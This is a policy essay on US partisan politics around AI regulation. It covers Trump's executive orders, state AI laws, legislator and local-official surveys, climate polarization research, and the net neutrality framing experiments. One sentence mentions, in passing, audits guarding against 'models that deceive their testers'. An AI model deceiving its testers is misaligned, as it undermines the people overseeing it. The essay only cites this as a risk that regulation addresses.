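On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order as one of 78 Biden-era actions. His justification, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), criticised diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI. The AI order was 59th on the list, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

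Trump repealed the AI order along with many of his predecessor's other orders, including ones on prescription drug prices and a council of science advisers. This weakens the case that the safety rules failed because of their association with social policy, since the AI order might have been repealed even without its equity provisions.

Three days later the administration gave reasons specific to AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) criticises Biden's order for "onerous and unnecessary government control" and for burdening companies. In a single line, it also calls for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's new order, which the fact sheet describes, contains the same phrase (Federal Register, 2025). Supporters of the repeal also attacked the safety side directly. The Washington Times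 (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrating the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for. A "decel" is someone who wants to slow AI down.

Trump's new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI. So officials could keep some of the work after removing its legal basis. The government's AI Safety Institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He was dismissing safety itself as a subject, so a dislike of equity provisions can't explain the remark.

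### The order against "woke AI"

The administration attacked social content much more directly in July 2025, when Trump signed an order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and listed critical race theory, "transgenderism" and unconscious bias among the ideas that DEI brings into models. One of its examples was a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025).

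The order also bundled AI rules with contested social content, this time associated with the right. Its first rule, which would suit buyers of any politics, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second requires models to be neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Both apply only to government purchases, and Trump wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work. Democrats who want accurate models might support the first rule and still oppose the order because of the second.

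Trump also blamed equity for slowing the industry. Brookings, a think tank, quotes him describing Biden's approach as "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" and saying that it meant "the end" of AI development. He thus combined the complaints about burdens and ideology, and a listener who accepted both together would have no reason to separate the safety tests from the rest of Biden's approach.

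The Trump administration separated AI safety measures from contested social content in one case. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. According to the R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting the guide's references to misinformation, DEI and climate change, but not abolishing the guide. A Republican White House was therefore willing to keep a document about AI risk without its social content, though keeping voluntary advice is much easier than keeping a requirement.

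### What divided state legislators

State legislatures offer closer comparisons, because the same lawmakers sometimes considered AI bills with and without contested content. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of legislators with a study of regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can turn a new subject into a partisan one:

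- **The definition of the problem.** Lawmakers may see an AI system as software that nobody can inspect, which is a new problem, or as a source of racial injustice, on which the parties already disagree.
- **The policy tool.** A duty to notify people divides the parties less than a binding rule or a larger government agency.
- **The people involved.** Academics may reassure both sides, while a contest between businesses and civil rights groups tends to divide them.
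- **The policy area.** A bill about policing or insurance brings in the lobby groups and party positions that already surround those subjects.

Culture-war content divides lawmakers mainly by changing how the problem is defined, though it can also affect who testifies and which older dispute the bill seems to be part of. These other factors can also divide lawmakers when a bill has no culture-war content.

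For the survey, the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The parties largely agreed about the danger. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something easy to address. They disagreed more about what to do, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal regulation. Republicans were also 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's expertise in AI. These gaps are about the size of government, and social issues aren't needed to explain them. Republicans were also much less supportive of a proposal to bring in more skilled immigrants in technical fields.

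Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap between the parties has to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. The survey is good evidence of the large gaps over regulation, but it may have missed modest gaps where Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference.

They then studied votes in three states:

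| State and year | What the measure did | Place of race in the debate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Sponsors dropped a requirement to show the software was free of bias | Passed unanimously |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required notice and consent when employers use AI to review video interviews | Little; the debate was about privacy and notice | Bipartisan support |
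| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers using AI report applicants' race and ethnicity | Central | A small group of Republicans voted against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Central | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition in policing and schools | One concern among several | Some Republicans in favour |

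Idaho comes closest to a controlled comparison because legislators considered the same bill before and after the contested content was removed. Supporters first argued that software used in pretrial release decisions let in racial bias. One representative denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' group called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor replied that the main problem was that nobody could see how the software weighed different facts. The bill narrowly got out of committee, and the sponsor then offered to amend it to focus on transparency. Both chambers passed the bill after an amendment removed the bias requirement.

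The sponsor and most of the legislators were Republicans, and they knew which party the bill came from, so the argument about race can't have lost support merely by making the bill seem Democratic. But removing the bias requirement also made the law weaker and easier to obey, since lawmakers doubted that anyone could certify software as free of bias. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts released more defendants without bail, had helped to write the bill and lobbied for it throughout. Any of these things may have won votes for the final bill.

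The comparison between the two Illinois measures has the same difficulty. The second measure added race, but it also added paperwork, and some opponents objected to the burden on small businesses. In Colorado, witnesses from ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill or demanded major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

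Colorado's 2022 law shows that raising discrimination does not always produce a party-line vote. The law was strict, and witnesses discussed racial bias in facial recognition, yet it won votes from some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill a year earlier. Six academics supported the 2022 bill, and the industry sent only two opponents. Race was no longer the only subject of debate, and the bill restricted police departments and schools instead of private businesses.

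Jacobson and colleagues also doubt that all of the early agreement was real. Some Republicans may have accepted a duty of notice to head off stronger rules, while some Democrats accepted it as a first step towards them. A bill with no contested content can pass easily because it does little. The study covers only laws that passed, none about catastrophic risk.

A larger survey of local officials shows how much the parties differed before Biden's order. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and public attention to AI surged. A sudden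 increase in attention to AI therefore does not necessarily divide officials by party.

The second wave ended about four months before Biden signed his order, so it can't show whether the order reversed the trend. Across both waves, 72% of officials favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", compared with 52% for auditing hiring systems for bias. The first result hints that safety rules can include general language about fairness and still get broad support, though Democrats were keener on both policies. The bias audit was also a more specific demand on employers, which may be why fewer officials favoured it.

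### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which was about discrimination from the start. It required businesses using AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take steps to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that put members of protected groups at an unfair disadvantage. The law didn't require testing for catastrophic risks, so it is an example of social content in AI regulation, but only loosely an example of joining that content to AI safety measures.

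Most early criticism concerned cost and scope. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), critics objected to the law's breadth, its burden on businesses adopting AI and uncertainty about how to comply. The state postponed the law until 30 June 2026, but it never took effect. Scace (2026) recounts in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April while a lawsuit continued. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement.

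The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Businesses must instead meet transparency and record-keeping requirements when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, who also gain certain rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that it had broad bipartisan support.

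Colorado's change resembles Idaho's, where lawmakers dropped provisions on discrimination, kept those on transparency and won support from both parties. But Colorado's new law is also much cheaper to comply with, because it drops requirements such as impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and a European agreement to delay parts of the EU's AI Act.

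The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, still objected to burdens after Colorado's replacement law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which helps to separate the business objections from the ideological ones. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber's submission of 26 October 2026, asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules before enforcing them, or to allow a grace period, and to calculate what the rules would cost.

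Opponents can also keep using a contested provision as an example in ideological attacks after it is dropped. In July, two months after Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the ban.

New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, concerns the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models, and leaves out discrimination. AI Law Tracker lists it as enacted, with a date of 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's replacement. Federal opponents can still target laws of this kind. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a national framework that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025) does not list frontier safety among the areas he promised to spare, which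 are child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI.

The two state laws also regulate different businesses. Colorado's original law reached ordinary employers, lenders and insurers, while New York's frontier safety law affects a small number of AI developers. If the New York law lasts longer, the fact that fewer businesses have a reason to fight it could explain the difference as well as its subject matter could.

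### Mixed laws that both parties defended

Both parties have sometimes protected AI laws with contested content in them. In summer 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by denying states that did so money from a $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision from Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors had opposed it, along with state legislators and attorneys general from both parties.

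The provision would have covered state AI laws of every kind, including Colorado's law on discrimination, which was still on the books. Republicans voted almost unanimously to leave the states alone, so Colorado's law had probably not made all AI regulation unacceptable to them. But a senator who disliked that law could still defend the right of other states to write their own. Republicans were also less united than the margin suggests. By December the White House and Republican leaders were again trying to get a pause on state laws through Congress, this time in a defence bill.

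Texas is another example. In November 2025 nine Republican and seven Democratic state senators wrote to Cruz and his fellow Texas senator John Cornyn to defend their state's AI law. Their letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump’s order targeting state AI laws* (2025), praised the law for preventing discrimination, protecting privacy, fighting child pornography and holding technology companies to account. Conservative Republicans were thus willing to publicly defend an anti-discrimination measure. The law's other protections may have made this easier, and so may the vagueness of the word "discrimination", which can include discrimination against conservatives.

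Child protection is the issue that has been joined to AI rules most successfully. Cruz opposed broad AI regulation, but he and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which targets fake explicit images of real people. The bill had 16 co-sponsors from both parties in July 2024. Cruz praised it as a "tailored solution to a real problem" in the same speech in which he dismissed existential dangers. Child protection appeals strongly to conservatives, but it is not a culture-war issue in the sense used here because Democrats want it too. Its success shows that adding a second subject to an AI bill need not divide the parties, but not how Democrats would react if that subject were a position they reject.

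### Opposition to safety rules without social content

In 2026, after the equity provisions were gone, the White House reconsidered safety testing. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April because it could find and exploit security flaws, an ability that alarmed some federal officials. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Trump signed an order on 2 June asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

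The order partly restored Biden's safety agenda and went further in one respect, by having the government itself test models before their release. But participation is voluntary, and the text rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence or permit. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. The White House put off signing it in May, and Trump said he feared it would weaken the American lead over China. Removing the social content may have made the administration more willing to accept testing, but it still objected to compulsory rules.

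Trump's statements continued to vary that autumn. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). His stated condition concerned China, not race or gender. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The October polling showed that most Republican voters still wanted stricter regulation after the "hoax" remark.

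Safety proposals from inside the industry met similar resistance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Although all of these measures concern safety, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Cruz had made the same charge against AI companies more than two years earlier.

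The dispute is strong evidence that safety rules can attract partisan opposition without a social policy attached. It is weaker evidence of how such rules would fare on their own, because Anthropic had been fighting the administration over military uses of its models since early in the year. Some Republicans may have reacted to Anthropic as much as to the plan.

### Why these cases say little about voters

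So much else changed along with the social content that its effect on Republican support is hard to isolate. AI developers had little presence in state capitals when Idaho and Illinois passed their first laws, but Jacobson and colleagues report that the developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated. From 2025, the debate over AI rules was also about whether states or Washington should write them, which divided Republicans. Competition with China gave the White House a reason to resist any rule that might slow American companies. Each of these could have reduced Republican support for a safety measure, even if the loss was attributed to the measure's equity provisions.

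Politicians also choose their public reasons with an audience in mind. A senator who opposes an AI rule because it would cost companies money may call it left-wing if that is more popular with voters, and another who dislikes its equity provisions may prefer to talk about innovation. We can therefore tell from the texts which arguments Republicans thought worth making, but not which one decided a vote.

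The same politicians can later change public opinion. If party cues work on AI as they did in Cohen's experiments, Republican voters who hear their leaders call AI testing a left-wing project could come to see it that way, even if the testing rule has no social content.

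## Whether keeping AI safety separate would prevent a partisan split

If party leaders can turn voters against AI testing without mentioning a social issue, advocates may gain little by avoiding such issues. Some people who work on AI safety want the movement to stay out of all other disputes, while others want it to join forces with people who are angry about AI for other reasons. A third group expects a partisan fight whatever advocates do.

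### The case for separation

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and who tweets about zoning reform between television appearances. Viewers would start to wonder how real the threat was. The essay argues that people who think AI could kill everyone invite the same doubt when they post about housing or campus culture.

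The essayist distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the cause can't do without, from "hobby politics", which is everything else. The first includes licensing, treaties and control over computing power, and the second includes immigration, feminism and the Middle East. The essayist would have AI safety organisations take no position on hobby politics and endorse candidates, if at all, only on the basis of AI safety. People with more public roles would keep more of their other opinions to themselves. The movement would also deliberately recruit champions on both the left and the right.

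The astronomer's problem differs from a disagreement spillover because her tweets would hurt her credibility even with viewers who like her zoning ideas. Tweeting about zoning would suggest that she doesn't believe her own warning. Bonomi's trade experiment offers some evidence against this effect, since adding an abortion stance that listeners shared did not make the trade advice less persuasive. But Bonomi's speaker was a politician, whom people expect to have opinions on everything, and a trade pact is not an emergency. Nobody seems to have tested whether unrelated opinions make a scientist's warning of a catastrophe less persuasive.

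Some advocates of separation worry most about AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as racial bias in models, because many people associate it with the left. They would neither merge AI safety with it nor attack it. They also want experts and companies to agree on technical standards before the parties take an interest, as happened with aviation safety and the ozone layer. These precedents are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because advocates chose them for having stayed out of partisan politics. A test of whether early agreement works would also have to count the subjects on which experts agreed early but that became partisan anyway.

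### The case for a broader coalition

Which political issues a person considers essential to AI safety, and which they consider side interests, depends on what they think the danger is. One critic of the essay expects AI to give a few people dictatorial power before it escapes anyone's control, and fears that some safety proposals would help them gain that power by reserving the technology for them. This critic sees preventing concentrated power as part of AI safety, and thinks avoiding the subject to keep both parties comfortable would mean ignoring the most likely route to disaster.

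Present harms may also share a cause with severe ones. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First. McCoy calls job losses, surveillance, data centres and harm to children the "symptoms", and says the disease is billionaire investors and executives without guardrails. The remedies overlap too, since independent audits and legal liability could guard against both chatbots that harm teenagers and models that deceive their testers.

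McCoy argues that AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees, has reported raising more than $75 million, while a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. On this view, severe risks may not get onto the agenda at all unless advocates connect them to other causes.

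Most bundling experiments can't test this argument because they measured opinions, not willingness to act. Suppose 80% of voters support a testing rule on its own, 20% oppose it, and 1% of each side calls Congress about it. Supporters who call would outnumber opponents who call by 0.6% of the electorate. If a broader campaign cut support to 70% but doubled the share of callers on each side to 2%, that lead would grow to 0.8%. If 3% of opponents called instead, it would shrink to 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a less popular bundle might still put more pressure on legislators, depending on how much it angers the other side.

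Another critic, replying beneath *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, thinks the left is the natural ally because it already wants to restrict AI. The critic says safety-minded people who were "allergic to the left" went to work for AI companies and helped them race. The essayist answers that much of the left considers AI a scam and so doesn't believe it is powerful enough to be dangerous. The essayist also names Republicans who have voiced concern, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Polls offer some support for both views, since Democrats are keener on strict regulation but most Republicans want it too. Polls can't show which alliance would pass a law sooner, so that remains a political judgement.

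Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. Leicht told Transformer that a campaign that tried to address everyone's worries might drop severe risks, and that demands that rally a crowd, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the alliance that fought the federal ban on state AI laws as "almost impossibly broad". The alliance was very good at blocking a bill, but its members agree much less about what should pass instead. This gives reason to doubt that a large coalition would pass safety rules, but it doesn't show that a small one would do better.

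The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because the essayist mainly warns against taking positions on subjects like immigration and feminism, while McCoy wants to campaign on jobs, children and surveillance. Bonomi's experiments provide evidence about the first kind of addition but little about the second. Economic additions to climate packages left support unchanged in one experiment and made the packages more attractive in the other, so a campaign about AI and jobs would not necessarily lose voters, though one about abortion probably would. Nobody has tested McCoy's claim that people who join over jobs will come to care about extinction, or Leicht's fear that they will push the issue of extinction aside.

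### How climate change divided the parties

The essayist's main example is climate change, which divided the parties even though advocates of climate action appealed to universal values by talking about polar bears and our children's future. The essayist says this happened partly because fossil fuel companies spent decades portraying it as a left-wing cause, and partly because the proposed remedies resembled things the left already wanted. The essayist adds that activists then took up every other progressive cause, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a package. Only this last reason is about bundling climate policy with other causes, and it has the least research behind it.

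Surveys recorded an early step in the division in autumn 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed the country immediately before and after the campaign. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, a summary of their work in Resources, reports that most Americans believed both times that warming was real, harmful and worth fighting. Those totals stayed stable, but opinion became more politicised.

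The parties at first drew apart on global warming even though Republicans became more worried on at least one measure. Gallup's *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* reports that the share of Republicans who expected warming to threaten them seriously in their lifetimes rose from 21% in 1997 to 29% in 2008. Among Democrats it rose from 36% to 50%, so the gap widened from 15 points to 21. On a different Gallup question, the gap in the share who worried "a great deal" about warming grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

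Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seemed to divide by party only as they learned about the subject and where political leaders stood on it. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing views on climate change and evolution, both of which many conservatives reject. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical of climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. This suggests that they learned their doubts about climate change from political debate and had other reasons for doubting evolution. AI testing is probably more like climate change, since few people grew up with a view of it.

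*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage. It found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, was linked to messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. In the paper's experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it.

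In the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, written for general readers, the same researchers describe how lopsided the coverage was. At times Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change, and at least 90% of their messages favoured climate science or action. Republicans appeared less and less, and their message was mixed. Under George W. Bush, fewer than a fifth of their statements cast doubt on the science. Al Gore, whom about 75% of Republicans disliked, featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories in 2007, the year after his film *An Inconvenient Truth* was released.

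These findings weaken the case for separation. If Gore put Republicans off mainly because he was a well-known Democrat, climate advocates could have lost them even by staying silent on every other cause. But none of this research measured how often activists tied the climate to abortion or immigration, so it can't show that bundling did no harm. The essayist's claim that bundling did harm is a plausible reading of history, but it isn't backed by data.

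The emphasis on Democratic politicians is contested. Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* contrasts it with the common view that industry and its conservative allies misled the public. The two accounts can both be true, because companies can influence voters by influencing politicians. Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry's campaign may have affected Republican officeholders. News coverage may also matter less than the people around a voter. Using a statistical model, the econometrician Jan Magnus and co-authors found that social pressure shaped American opinion on climate change much more than the media did.

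The Green New Deal offers the strongest case that bundling contributes to a partisan split. A team led by Abel Gustafson reported in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (2019) that Republican support fell as people became familiar with the plan and that the fall was associated with conservative media. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* adds that support fell far more among Republicans who regularly watched Fox News. Regular viewers differ from other Republicans in many ways, so Fox may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a likely explanation is that the bundle gave opponents something to attack and conservative media publicized it to Republicans. Opponents would have had less to attack in a narrower plan, but they might have attacked it too.

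### Whether AI will divide the parties anyway

Some people in the field expect AI safety to be partisan by 2028 regardless of what advocates say. They reason that politicians take opposing sides on whatever voters care about, and that voters will soon care a lot about AI. They advise keeping the subject out of the headlines for as long as possible and quietly passing useful laws in the meantime. Merkley and Stecula describe the same trade-off in their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, where attention gets a problem onto the agenda but also attracts politicians, whose opposing messages divide the public.

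Recent events offer this view some support. Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked a plan for AI safety legislation that contained no social policy, and the industry has money to spend on its own message. But these events don't show that a deep division is inevitable. Climate coverage featured many Democrats making the case for action and few Republicans, whereas Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn have written AI safety bills of their own, and President Trump has contradicted himself. Among local officials, the partisan gap on regulating AI narrowed after ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. The forecast for 2028 is a guess about how politicians will behave, based on a few earlier issues.

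Even if some partisan division is coming, its size and timing matter. A 20-point gap with most Republicans still in favour of a rule is very different from a 50-point gap with most of them against it. Public opinion on climate change took years to move from one to the other, and an AI safety law could pass in that time. After the parties divide, a law needs one party to control Congress and the presidency, as Democrats did when they passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 without a Republican vote. Three years later, Republicans cut short many of its clean energy tax credits.

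Whether advocates' restraint would delay the division depends on who notices the advocates. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response to the movement is "Who are you guys?" Voters who have never heard of a researcher can't be put off by their views on immigration. Journalists and congressional staff are more likely to know who the researchers are, and an opponent can show an old post to millions. Separation therefore probably matters most for senators who sponsor bills and the few scientists who appear on television, and much less for everyone else. This too is a judgement, because no study has measured how many voters know the social views of anyone in AI safety.

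### Messengers from both parties

Advocates can also choose who makes the case. In Bonomi's study, using separate speakers for abortion and trade prevented the loss among pro-choice listeners. Republicans preferred climate packages with bipartisan sponsors. Merkley and Stecula cite research in which Republicans became less likely to deny climate change after hearing Republican leaders accept the science.

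A messenger who has changed sides may be especially persuasive. Merkley and Stecula describe a 2019 study that used statements by Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who once opposed genetically modified crops and later defended them. People who heard his old argument followed by his new one became more favourable to the crops than people who heard only the scientific case. A conservative who once dismissed AI risk as hype might likewise persuade other conservatives more than someone who has always worried about it. Few such converts exist in any movement, and nobody has run the experiment with AI.

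Recruiting champions in both parties conflicts with keeping social issues out of the debate, because nearly every politician prominent enough to help has well-known opinions on immigration and abortion. Voters would associate an AI bill with Hawley's and Sanders's opinions on those issues even if both senators spoke only about AI. Recruiting both could still work if Republicans heard about the bill mainly from Hawley and Democrats mainly from Sanders.

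### Informing people before they learn the parties' positions

The most direct test of whether keeping an issue separate from the culture war prevents a partisan split is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Like AI safety rules, it was technical, unfamiliar and popular with both parties' voters. In a 2022 poll that first explained the issue, 65% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted to restore net neutrality rules. But by then, Democratic politicians supported the rules and Republican politicians opposed them.

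Kashner and Stalinski (2024), in *Preempting polarization*, gave 851 Republicans the same information in one of two orders. One part was a slide show about the political fight over net neutrality, with pictures of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and angry protesters. The other was a pair of videos, one for net neutrality and one against, that didn't mention party. After the videos, participants wrote at least 20 words about the argument that had convinced them. At the end, each person could split a 50-cent bonus with a charity that campaigns for net neutrality. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 841 Democrats.

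The table shows the results, with standard errors in brackets for the donations.

| | Saw party positions first | Saw arguments first | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans convinced by the case for net neutrality | 42.1% | 58.1% | +16.0 |
| Democrats convinced by the case for net neutrality | 84.9% | 77.3% | −7.6 |
| Share of bonus Republicans donated | 14.7% | 21.6% | +6.9 (2.2) |
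| Share of bonus Democrats donated | 32.8% | 34.2% | +1.4 (2.6) |

Knowing the parties' positions changed how people responded to the same videos. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 19 points in the experiment where they watched the videos first and 43 points in the one where they learned the parties' positions first.

The donations are the better test of prevention, because by then both groups had seen the arguments and the party fight. Republicans who had considered the arguments first gave about 11 cents to the charity, compared with 7 cents for those who had seen the party fight first. Learning that their party was opposed did not wipe out the opinion they had already formed. Some of the effect seems to have lasted. In a survey about a month later, disguised as a study of several technologies, the arguments-first group rated net neutrality at 70 out of 100 and the other group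 at 66. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% or 9% of the time, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Among Democrats, the order made no clear difference to donations. Kashner and Stalinski suggest that Democrats may have already supported net neutrality too strongly for their party's endorsement to add much, or that they saw less need to donate once they knew their party was working on the issue. Democrats might also find it harder to go against their party. But the difference between the estimates for the two parties could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that Republicans and Democrats respond differently.

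"Preempting" is also a strong word for the result, because Republicans still gave about 13 points less of their bonus than Democrats when they saw the arguments first, compared with 18 points less when they saw the party fight first. The experiment also doesn't show why the order mattered. People may have weighed the arguments more fairly before they knew the party line, or they may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just written.

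For AI, the result suggests that advocates should explain testing rules to Republicans before their leaders settle on a position, and should include the case against the rules. It doesn't show that early information would protect a rule from contested social content, because the experiment tested information against an explicit party position. The treatment would also be hard to reproduce outside a survey, because participants had to watch both videos to the end and were offered a bonus for the best written answers. A campaign can put the same videos online, but most of the people who choose to watch them will already care about AI.
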